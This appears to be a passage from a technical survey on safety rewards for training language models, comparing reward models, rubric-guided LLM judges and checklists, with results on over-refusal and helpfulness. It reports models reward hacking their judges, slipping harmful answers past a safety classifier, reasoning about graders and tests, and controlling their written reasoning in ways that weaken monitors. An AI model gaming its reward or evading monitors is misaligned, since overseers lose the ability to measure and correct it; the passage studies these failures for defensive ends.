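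If this pattern holds in safety training, and a judge over-rewards a phrase that often appears in correct refusals, the model should learn to use that phrase early, while the reward is also producing real improvements.

How quickly a feature spread after that depended on how easily the model could produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the special format in 66 percent of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95 percent. With a bonus for the special format, the share of responses using it took about 140 steps to grow from 20 to 30 percent, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1 point.

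Hacking also made the model worse at answering health questions. After training on health questions without a planted feature, the model scored 47.4 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, up from 42.8 before training. When the planted feature was self-praise, it scored 36.1. But some of the hacked models showed no drop on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences that the models had learned to exploit.

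The team also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It can read the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted feature. The agent compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, tests it with its own code, and narrows down the step where the change began. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. The largest error was 82 steps, in the format run, where the start was hardest to define.

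Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected every case, but was off by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on the model behind it. Monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six cases. Self-praise or a stock phrase can look harmless in a single response and becomes suspicious only when it spreads to many responses. All six runs contained hacking, so they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A real judge may also have several biases at once, which would be harder to separate.

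### The harm that Jev passed

Lee and colleagues ran the safety experiment that most closely tests these questions. In their offline checks, Jev had confidently passed about 11 percent of harmful responses. To find out whether a model would learn to exploit these misses, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. For harmful prompts, the standard reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. For other prompts, the model earned reward for not refusing.

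Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, also scored the rollouts but did not affect the reward. Lee and colleagues used their verdicts to calculate two figures:

- The share is the percentage of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed.
- The amount is the number of those passed responses as a percentage of all responses to harmful prompts.

The share of harmful responses that Jev passes can rise even as their number falls. In one Llama run, Qwen3Guard flagged 103 responses per 1,000 as harmful in the first 50 steps, and Jev passed about 15 of them. In steps 150 to 299, Qwen3Guard flagged only 30 per 1,000, and Jev passed about 5. The number that Jev passed fell by almost two-thirds, but the share rose from 14 to 18 percent because training removed the harm that Jev caught faster than the harm that it missed. The share alone might therefore suggest that the model was learning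 to fool Jev.

Lee and colleagues call a run an escape if the amount rises and the 95 percent confidence interval for the change excludes zero. The table shows the first Llama run with each of three rewards, as measured by Qwen3Guard.

| Reward | Harmful responses | Share passed | Amount passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14% → 18% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14% → 24% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
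| WildGuard's probability | 8.8% → 0.4% | 3% → 55% | 0.27% → 0.21% |

The team trained the two models in 11 runs with Jev's probability as the reward, some with different settings or an added helpfulness term. The amount fell in all 11 runs as measured by Qwen3Guard, with statistical significance in seven, and in 10 runs as measured by gpt-oss-120b.

The yes/no reward used the same judge but gave 1 point if the probability of harm was below 50 percent and 0 otherwise. In both Llama runs the amount rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 points, which met the criterion for escape. The trained models still did better than the untrained model on a standard test of harmful requests, so a developer who relied on that test would have accepted the reward. The team did not try the yes/no reward on Qwen.

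GRPO's normalization is a likely explanation. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are refusals that Jev scores 0.99, and the eighth is a harmful response that it scores 0.94. With the probability reward, the harmful response gets an advantage of −2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small gap. With the yes/no reward, all eight score 1, so the group produces no update. On Llama, all eight rewards were identical in 92 percent of harmful-prompt groups with the yes/no reward, compared with 70 to 75 percent in the two main runs with the probability reward.

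Much of the increase came from medical and mental-health prompts, where the amount rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points in the two runs. On the remaining prompts it rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, which was not significant. The team chose this split after seeing the results, and the difference was not confirmed with gpt-oss-120b. Breaking the figures down by topic still seems worthwhile, since a small overall rise can hide a large one in a sensitive category.

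The two runs with WildGuard as the judge show why one reference judge is not enough. The share of responses that gpt-oss-120b labelled unsafe rose in both runs, in one of them from 0.95 to 2.01 percent, but the share that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe did not change significantly. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Of 310 such responses from late in training, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 unsafe.

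### Audits by people and outside judges

Reference judges can also overestimate a problem. Lee and colleagues had people label 200 late rollouts from two Llama runs with the probability reward. Of these, 60 were responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. Only 13 percent of the 60 were harmful by the final human label (confidence interval 5 to 23 percent). The team concludes that the reference judges overestimated how much harm Jev had confidently passed by a factor of seven to nine.

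The human labels are also uncertain. If one annotator's vote had been enough to call a response harmful, the figure would have been 33 percent instead of 13. The audit covered only the end of training, so it cannot show whether the figure was rising or falling.

Human review is still needed, since GPT-4o mini caught none of the 10 confident misses in this sample and the frontier models caught only one. Reviewers should focus on responses that passed but that a reference judge flags. Only about 0.1 percent of the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard rated safe were harmful, after weighting the sample to match the full set of rollouts.

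Outside judges can disagree with each other more than people do. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges with no rubric compared science answers from before and after training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1 percent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90 percent. A developer with only one of these judges would have confidently concluded that training had improved the answers or made them worse, depending on the judge.

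Keeping these judges out of the reward matters because training would otherwise optimize against their scores too, and the developer would lose an independent measurement. Checking a few hundred responses every 20 steps or so also takes far less compute than scoring every rollout with a strong judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, have it write ten responses, and calculate how likely the model would be to write them without the rubric. The difference in log-probability with and without the rubric should shrink as the model learns what the rubric requires. In four training runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the frontier models' scores, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of when those scores did. When the weak judge supplied the reward, the measure stopped improving partway through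 training, while the reward kept rising until the end. A developer could use the measure to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't show what the model is exploiting. The method has only been tried on medicine, science and health questions, and it would miss behaviour that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

Some developers train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that if one model overrates a response, the others will not. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites earlier research in which such ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Models that share a weakness will all overrate responses that exploit it, and each extra model adds to the cost of training.

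Yang and colleagues get some of the same effect from a single judge by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step. The judge scores all the responses to a prompt on the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable, but no single criterion counts toward the reward every time. The table shows the stronger judge's average score for Qwen3-8B over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medical test | Science test |
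|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Leaving out half the rubric's criteria hardly changed the best scores during training, so the method mainly slows the decline that follows. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points with the full rubric. A safety rubric would need to keep its most important rules in place at every step. If the criterion against disallowed content were left out at half the steps, a dangerous answer would go unpunished at those steps.

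Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, target padding directly. Their reward, FORK, splits a response into sentences and has a grader decide which are both necessary and factually correct. Precision P is the fraction that pass, and coverage C is the weighted share of the rubric that the response meets. In its simplest form, the reward is

reward = 2PC / (P + C)

A padded answer with coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.25 gets a score of 0.38, while a tighter answer with 0.6 on both measures gets 0.6.

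The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions. With a reward for coverage alone, the answers became almost four times as long, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained model's in only 3 percent of comparisons. With FORK, the answers were about one and a half times as long as the originals and won 68 percent of comparisons, while coverage fell only from 35.7 to 32.5 percent. Adding general criteria for necessity and correctness to the rubric barely helped, and those answers won 4 percent. A much simpler method than FORK, rewarding the model whenever a grader preferred its answer to the untrained model's, produced answers that won almost as often, at 65 percent, but had lower coverage.

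In a safety setting, FORK should discourage lectures, because no criterion calls for them. It would do little to discourage accurate instructions for causing harm, because every sentence in them can be correct and a careless grader might consider every sentence necessary. A developer would therefore still need a separate safety score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes reward hacking to adding up scores across criteria. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may earn no more reward than a reminder to drink water, so a model can make up for a missing decision by meeting easier criteria. After training on a sum of medical criteria, one model replied to "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case.

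The paper's remedy, ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five phases of a medical protocol. A response earns a phase's points only if it meets all of that phase's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares ProRubric with other rewards for training Qwen3-4B. Coverage is the score on the kind of criteria used in training, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

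| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. This supports the paper's argument against summing scores. But in medicine, having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score worked as well as ProRubric, without rewriting the rubric. Every trained model also remained far below the untrained one on appropriateness, so summing is only part of the problem. The phase scores are still added together, and extra material can still earn points.

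Multiplying the reward by a safety score or using a safety gate already prevents a response from offsetting a serious violation with high scores on other criteria. All-or-nothing groups do the same within a rubric by giving credit only when a response meets every criterion in the group.

A developer can also look for gaps in the rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a response that gets full marks despite a serious defect, and a second confirms the defect. A third then revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. On nine sets of response pairs, the revised rubrics favoured the better response 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written in one go and 74.0 percent for the best existing method. On the safety set, the gain over rubrics written in one go was smaller, from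 89.9 to 91.6 percent. Models trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method finds only the weaknesses that the first model exploits, and a model in training may exploit others.

### Reasoning about the grader

The trained models in these experiments repeated whatever had scored well, which did not require awareness that a judge existed. A reasoning model can also reason about how its work will be graded, and OpenAI tracks this in its system card for GPT-6 Astra.

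OpenAI calls a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored "verbalized metagaming". "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test should measure. GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the model's chain of thought and flags both. OpenAI notes that these flags are interpretations of the text and cannot prove that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

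Verbalized metagaming increased slightly during Astra's training, though the amount varied between datasets. OpenAI had seen the same with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In evaluations, Astra's rates were sometimes higher than Sol's and sometimes lower. Metagaming was much more common in a test with a decoy server that the model was not supposed to attack than in simulated everyday coding work. In the decoy test, it was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. That is a reasonable question about a strange task and not in itself an attempt to cheat.

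Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, measured a related behaviour: how often models mention that a situation might be a test. At a high reasoning setting, Astra did so in 41 percent of samples and GPT-5.5 in 28 percent. Astra's rate was 51 percent at the highest setting. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not strong evidence about its alignment.

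These measurements depend on the model writing its thoughts down. Astra often produces short or empty chains of thought, and it has more control over them than earlier models. When told to reason in a particular way, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 61 percent of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct reward on the chain of thought, and it is still investigating where the control comes from. If the rate of verbalized metagaming falls in a later model, the model could be metagaming less or just writing about it less. OpenAI is looking into monitors that use the model's internal activations instead of its written reasoning.

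## Choosing one source or both

A developer can choose between a reward model and a judge by comparing the models trained with each, both on requests a model should refuse and on requests it should answer. Comparing the rewards themselves doesn't work, because reward models and judges score on different scales. Few experiments compare the trained models with everything else held fixed, and OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards comes closest.

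### Human labels or written rules

Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first learned from a helpful-only reward model. For the second, they added human-labelled safety comparisons to the reward model's training data, after fixing the missing refusals that had ruined their first attempt. Only the third used both sources, combining the helpful-only reward model with rule-based rewards from an LLM grader.

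Researchers on the team labelled responses from all three models without knowing which model wrote each one. The grader also scored responses to OpenAI's internal prompts and to two public sets. One was 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The other was 198 prompts from XSTest that look unsafe but are safe, like the question about killing a Python process.

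| Measure | Helpful-only | Human-labelled safety data | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation: no disallowed content | 93.6% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Human evaluation: safe requests not refused | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| Internal prompts: no disallowed content | 87.0% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Internal prompts: safe requests not refused | 97.8% | 84.4% | 95.0% |
| Unsafe WildChat prompts: no disallowed content | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
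| XSTest: safe requests not refused | 99.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

In the human evaluation, the rule-based model refused 3 percent of safe requests and the human-data model refused 15 percent. But the human-data model was the safest on every measure.

The human evaluation makes the difference in safety between the models look small because its safety figure covers all the responses, and 283 of the 353 prompts were safe to answer. Most responses were therefore unlikely to contain disallowed content. On the unsafe WildChat prompts, the helpful-only model produced disallowed content 31 percent of the time, the rule-based model 4 percent and the human-data model 0.2 percent.

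Mu and colleagues combine safety and usefulness into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages. In the human evaluation, the rule-based model scored 97.1, the helpful-only model 95.8 and the human-data model 91.7. The helpful-only model scored higher than the human-data model even though it complied with almost a third of unsafe WildChat prompts, while the human-data model complied with hardly any. An F1 score gives a point of safety and a point of usefulness roughly equal weight, which few developers would accept for serious harms.

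On 1,000 prompts like those from WildChat, the rule-based model would give about 38 more unsafe responses than the human-data model, but it would refuse about 40 fewer of 1,000 safe prompts like those in XSTest. If such safe prompts are ten times as common as unsafe ones, a developer who chooses the rule-based model avoids about ten needless refusals for every extra unsafe response. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful those responses are, which the study did not measure.

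XSTest probably understates how often the human-data model refuses safe prompts. The model refused about 9 of the 198 XSTest prompts, but 15 percent of the safe prompts in the human evaluation, which included the same 198. Most of the extra refusals therefore probably came from the other 85 or so, which were WildChat prompts that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged but the researchers considered safe. Because WildChat prompts come from real users, the model may refuse more safe requests in practice than its XSTest result suggests.

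The automatic results should be read with care because the same grader supplied the reward and measured the outcome. The team tested on new prompts and applied a cut-off to the grader's raw probabilities instead of using the fitted weights, but if the grader misses some kind of violation, training won't correct it and the evaluation won't reveal it. Two other tools ranked the models in the same order on the WildChat prompts. OpenAI's moderation model rated 99.0 percent of the human-data model's responses safe and 95.9 percent of the rule-based model's, while Llama Guard 2 rated 98.8 and 95.2 percent safe.

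Before reinforcement learning, the human-data model also learned to imitate ideal responses from annotators, while the rule-based model imitated synthetic ones. This difference probably doesn't explain the results, because in a medium-sized pair of models, the two were within about 2 points of each other on safety, over-refusal and refusal style after fine-tuning, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning. Neither version lost much general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the helpful-only model scored 75.9, the human-data model 75.6 and the rule-based model 74.4.

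Rules are appealing partly because they need few labels. To test this advantage, Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 responses, the number they had labelled to tune the grader's prompts. The resulting model did slightly worse than the full versions on both safety and over-refusal, and only 1.2 percent of its hard refusals were in the ideal style. They suggest that a reward model cannot learn where the refusal boundary lies from so little data. They call this a rough estimate because different people annotated the two datasets.

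### Adding rules to an existing reward model

A developer who already has a safety reward model doesn't need to discard it to use a judge. In experiments with the medium-sized model, Mu and colleagues added rule-based rewards to the reward model trained on human safety data. Over-refusal fell by 16 points. They then did the same with a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which also made the trained model too cautious. Over-refusal fell by 10 points and safety improved. (These differences follow the paper's text rather than its mislabelled table of raw results.)

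| Source of reward, medium-sized model | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|
| Human-data reward model | 93.8% |
| Human-data reward model and rules | 83.5% |
| Helpful-only reward model and rules | 76.7% |
| Outdated reward model | 0% |
| Outdated reward model and rules | 75.2% |
| Rules alone on safety prompts | 74.4% |

The outdated reward model provides the strongest case for adding a judge. The model trained with it alone never refused in the style of the current policy. Adding rules brought the results almost to the level of the model trained with a helpful-only reward model and rules, without any relabelling. The model trained with the human-data reward model did better on style than any version with rules, which suggests that good labels can teach style at least as well as explicit criteria, but it also refused far more often.

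The last row comes from a run in which the helpful-only reward model scored responses to ordinary prompts but not to safety prompts. Over-refusal rose slightly. This is the nearest OpenAI came to testing a judge alone, and it suggests that the results on safety prompts came mostly from the rules. The helpful-only score still has some value on those prompts because they include safe requests, and the rules do little to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

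The trained model also refused more safe requests when the team skipped fine-tuning on ideal responses. Changing the ratio of prompts that call for a hard refusal to prompts that call for an answer traded safety against over-refusal. A developer comparing two reward sources should therefore use the same prompts and starting model for both, because a difference in either could be mistaken for an effect of the reward.

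### Judges without a reward model

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that rewarding only safety can make a model refuse far too often. Qwen3-4B, trained on the guard classifier's verdicts alone, became almost perfectly safe but refused at an extremely high rate. Its win rate on Arena-Hard fell slightly and its scores in mathematics and programming hardly changed, so a developer watching only standard benchmarks could have missed the problem. A hybrid reward that also penalised excessive refusal and counted helpfulness avoided the over-refusal and raised safety from about 60 to more than 97 percent, as measured by WildGuard, a different guard classifier.

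*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) trains models that work behind a safety filter to avoid responses close to the filter's decision boundary. It compares three rewards: a guard classifier alone, a general reward model alone, and the two together. The guard alone did as well as or better than the reward model alone, and neither the combined reward nor the reward model alone was clearly better than the other. The paper's theory predicted that the reward model would be necessary, but the larger models improved without it, at least according to the LLM judge used for evaluation. The smallest model ended up refusing nearly everything, which the paper attributes to too little capacity.

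Larger models may be better at finding responses that are both safe and useful, and so may refuse less often. But a reward that relies on this is fragile, and a developer would have to monitor over-refusal throughout training.

Lee and colleagues tested another option, which is to have the judge assess helpfulness too, without a trained reward model. In the basic version of their reward, a lazy answer to a harmless question gets the same reward as a good one, provided it isn't a refusal. For harmless prompts, the extended version also asks the judge to rate how well the response fulfils the request, on a scale from 0 to 4. On 300 pairs of responses with known preferences, Jev's ratings favoured the better response 77 percent of the time.

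The table gives the results of two runs for each reward after 300 steps. The attacks are 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. The safe prompts, which look harmful, are the 1,319 in the hard part of OR-Bench. The last column shows how often gpt-oss-120b preferred the trained model's answers to ordinary instructions over the original model's.

| Model and reward | Attacks that succeeded | Safe prompts refused | Answers preferred |
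|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev's probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini's yes/no verdict on harm | 6.0%, 7.7% | 29.7%, 31.5% | 25.3%, 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | – |
| Jev's probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
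| Jev's probability and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |
| GPT-4o mini's yes/no verdict on harm | 17.0%, 19.7% | 19.2%, 15.5% | 17.8%, 25.6% |

Without the helpfulness question, both models became much safer but much worse at ordinary tasks. With it, gpt-oss-120b preferred Llama's answers to the original model's, and Qwen's did almost as well as its original's. The new answers were shorter, so length does not explain the preference. It may still reflect other biases in gpt-oss-120b, since nobody compared its choices with human ones.

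The helpfulness question did not solve over-refusal. One Qwen run refused 70 percent of the safe prompts, four times as many as before training. The two runs with the same reward differ by as much as 44 points in refusal rate, so two runs are too few to show whether the question helps or hurts. These prompts are deliberately difficult. On the easier XSTest prompts, Llama refused about as many as before training, but Qwen's refusals rose from 8 percent to 24 and 10 percent in its two runs.

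Results also depended on when training stopped. In one Llama run with GPT-4o mini's verdicts, attacks succeeded 73 percent of the time at step 100, 1.7 percent at step 200 and 7.7 percent at step 300. Even with Jev's probability and helpfulness, the attack success rate in one Llama run went from 5.7 to 11.0 to 1.7 percent. Lee and colleagues advise evaluating several checkpoints. Someone who compares reward sources using only one checkpoint from each run could easily pick the wrong source.

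The strongest argument for this approach is its low cost. In a run with the basic probability reward, scoring about 77,000 responses cost between $1.60 and $2.20 in calls to Jev, or less than $3 per 100,000 responses. Training took about six hours on one GPU. A small team can afford to repeat such a run many times. But the study didn't compare the approach with a trained reward model, and it covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

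### One verdict or a checklist for agents

An agent can cause harm before it responds to the user, for instance by deleting the wrong files, so its reward has to cover its actions as well as its response. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.1 to write a checklist for each task before training. The checklist covers which tools the agent uses, what inputs it gives them, whether its final response is safe, and whether it helped. One item might require the agent to call a particular search tool. Ordinary programs check almost all the items, and a judge model decides only whether the agent refused. Because most of the language model work is done before training, scoring rollouts takes little compute and is consistent.

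The team trained three models on 2,353 tasks, 85 percent of them harmful, and compared this reward with four alternatives. The first is a fixed rule that rewards refusals on harmful tasks and the use of safe tools on others. The second is Qwen3Guard's verdict of safe or unsafe. The third is direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of the responses that scored highest and lowest on the team's own checklists. The fourth is plain fine-tuning on safe examples. In the table, risk is the average of four agent safety tests, where lower is better, and tool use is the score on a standard test of calling functions correctly.

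| Training | Qwen3-8B: risk | Tool use | Qwen3-14B: risk | Tool use | GLM-4.7-Flash: risk | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| Fixed rule | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Guard verdict | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 60.7 | 11.8 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.1 | 57.6 | 38.1 | 57.0 | 36.8 | 65.0 |
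| Checklist | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

The models with the lowest risk scores had broken down. After DPO, Qwen3-14B and GLM-4.7-Flash wrote repetitive text or stopped calling tools, so they did little that an attacker could exploit. Among the models that still worked, those trained with the checklist always had the lowest risk. Their risk scores were 10 points lower than with the guard verdict on Qwen3-8B, but only 3 points lower on Qwen3-14B. The figures appear to come from single runs, so the smaller difference may be chance. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the checklist's clearer advantage was that training with it didn't break the model.

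The DPO results are weak evidence against preference training in general. Qwen3-8B wrote all the responses in the pairs, so the other two models were learning from its behaviour. The pairs also stayed fixed while the models changed. A reward model trained on the same checklists and used on fresh rollouts might have done better, but Loye and colleagues didn't include one.

On Qwen3-8B, removing the checklist items on response safety lowered the safety score (100 minus the risk) by 12 points, and removing those on tool choice lowered it by 5.7. Removing the items on tool inputs raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered tool use by 3.8, and removing the helpfulness items lowered tool use by less. A developer looking only at the safety score would have dropped both the tool-input and helpfulness items.

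In one test, the user asked the agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most agents trained in other ways deleted files that might have been unrecoverable, while the one trained with the checklist asked for confirmation first. A single verdict of "unsafe" at the end of such a task wouldn't identify which decision was wrong, and the agent could avoid the penalty equally well by refusing the task or by asking for confirmation.

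The tool-use scores don't measure over-refusal directly, because the test consists of ordinary function calls, few of which would prompt a refusal. Loye and colleagues also trained on synthetic tasks, so the results may not apply to agents working with real accounts and vague instructions.

### Averaging a reward model with a judge

Kim and Kumar (2026) use both a reward model and a judge on harmless prompts in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. Most other work uses only a helpfulness score on these prompts. Skywork, a general 8-billion-parameter reward model, scores the quality of the answer. The judge, GPT-5 mini, scores only whether the response refuses and how strongly, from a direct answer to a blanket shutdown with moralising. The reward is the average of the two scores. On harmful prompts, a moderation service scores the safety of the answer.

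A general reward model can distinguish a thorough answer from a vague one but may score a well-written refusal too highly, as OpenAI's first human-data reward model did. A judge that checks only for refusals can catch these but doesn't measure quality. Using both should make it hard to get a high reward on a harmless prompt without answering it well.

The study doesn't show how much the averaging helps, because every version the team trained used it. The versions tested a separate idea, which was to reward the model for exploring harmful interpretations of a harmful prompt in its reasoning while also rewarding a safe final answer. The team hoped this would make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The final 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety under attack and willingness to answer. A version rewarded only for safe answers scored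 0.892, and one that received both rewards as a single sum scored 0.910.

The combined measure is a quadratic mean, which treats imbalance more favorably than OpenAI's F1 score does. A model with 1.0 on safety and 0.8 on compliance gets 0.906, slightly more than a model with 0.9 on both. Compliance means only that the model didn't refuse, so the combined measure doesn't show whether its answers were good. A company that lets users read the model's reasoning could hardly use this method, since it teaches the model to put harmful material in that reasoning.

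In one failed version, the reward for harmful reasoning and the reward for safe answers applied to the whole response. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. The averaged reward on harmless prompts was the same as in the other versions. A badly designed reward for one kind of prompt can therefore worsen behaviour on another kind, even if the reward for that kind is well designed, because both update the same model.

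### Safe-completions and beneficial traits

OpenAI's comparison of safe-completions with refusal training, by Yuan and colleagues, is the largest of these studies but provides the least evidence about the choice of source. The controlled pair of models, which used a setup similar to o4-mini's, differed in fine-tuning as well as reward, so the experiment can't isolate the reward's effect. Fine-tuning had already taught the safe-completions model to choose among a full answer, a partial answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

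OpenAI tested both models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A reasoning model labelled each response safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of safe ones from 1 to 4. The safe-completions model was safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful on every type of prompt. The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point, was on malicious prompts. Part of this gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1, a response with safety education scores 2 and one with concrete alternatives scores 3. A model trained to offer alternatives is bound to score higher on this scale, though users may well find such responses more useful too.

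Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached a similar conclusion. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completions model's responses safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They judged the safe-completions model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. The share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower for the safe-completions model.

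GPT-5 and the older o3, which was trained to refuse, differed more than the controlled pair did. In the automatic evaluation, GPT-5 scored 9 points higher on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of GPT-5's responses safe, compared with 85 percent of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56 percent of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32 percent. But GPT-5 is also more capable and was trained on different data, so the controlled pair is better evidence for the method.

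The study also measured how harmful the failures were. Most comparisons of rewards leave this out, but a safety rate alone counts mild and serious failures the same. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. The controlled pair shifted in the same direction. Its safe-completions model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly mild.

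Another OpenAI experiment suggests that a small amount of reward data can have wide effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations. It did better than a model trained with the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. In one version, described in the full paper of the same title, the two models shared 95 percent of their training, and the remaining 5 percent rewarded one of them for good behaviour in conversations about health. The gains still extended to other subjects. OpenAI's account mentions physician-written rubrics for evaluation but doesn't describe what scored the responses in training, so the experiment isn't evidence for or against using judges. It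 is, however, a reason to test a safety reward well outside the subjects it covers.

### When to use each

For a general assistant, the evidence favours using both. In OpenAI's human evaluation, the rule-based model was nearly as useful as the helpful-only one and considerably safer. The hybrid reward for Qwen3-4B avoided the refusals that the guard alone produced. Lee and colleagues also needed a helpfulness score to keep ordinary answers good, although it came from the same judge. Having a second signal therefore matters more than whether it comes from a reward model, and a company that already has a helpfulness reward model can keep it.

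A reward model alone makes most sense where an unsafe response is much worse than a refusal and the developer already has good labels. It also costs little to run, because it scores each response in a single pass. OpenAI's rules use 13 to 18 propositions per response, depending on the type of request, and each needs a separate grader call. Eight responses to each of 500 requests would take 52,000 to 72,000 calls. Jev and the checklists for agents show that a judge can cost far less, but the cheapest graders in OpenAI's tests also caused the most over-refusal.

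| | Reward model alone | Judge alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Thousands of labelled responses, including bad refusals of safe requests (about 27,000 ratings at OpenAI) | A written policy and enough labels to test the judge (100 to set Jev's threshold, 518 to tune OpenAI's grader) | The judge's labels and a helpfulness reward model, which many developers already have |
| Cost | High before training, low for each response | Low before training, then from about $2 per small run to over a dozen large-model calls per response | The cost of running both, plus some work to balance the scores |
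| Control over detail | Indirect, through new or corrected labels | Direct, if the judge really follows the rubric | Direct for explicit rules, with the reward model covering qualities that are hard to write down |
| Typical failure | Excess caution caused by gaps in the labels | Blanket refusals or poor answers if the rubric covers only harm, and harmful responses that the judge confidently passes | One score outweighing the other |
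| Evidence favours it when | Unsafe responses are much worse than refusals, and good labels exist | The budget is small or the rules are easy to check, and the judge also scores helpfulness | The model serves the general public and has to handle many borderline requests |

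## Revising the reward when the policy or the judge changes

Companies revise their safety policies as models become more capable and people use them in new ways. Each revision makes part of the reward wrong, and the work needed to correct it depends on whether the reward comes from a reward model or a rubric-guided LLM judge. A hosted judge can also change when its provider releases a new version, which alters the reward even if the policy stays the same.

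### One policy change under each source

Suppose a company's policy told the model to refuse any question about how car thieves work. The company now wants the model to give general overviews but still refuse step-by-step guidance. Four responses to such a question might rank as follows before and after the change.

| Response | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 1 | 2 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 2 | 3 |
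| General overview | 3 | 1 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 4 | 4 |

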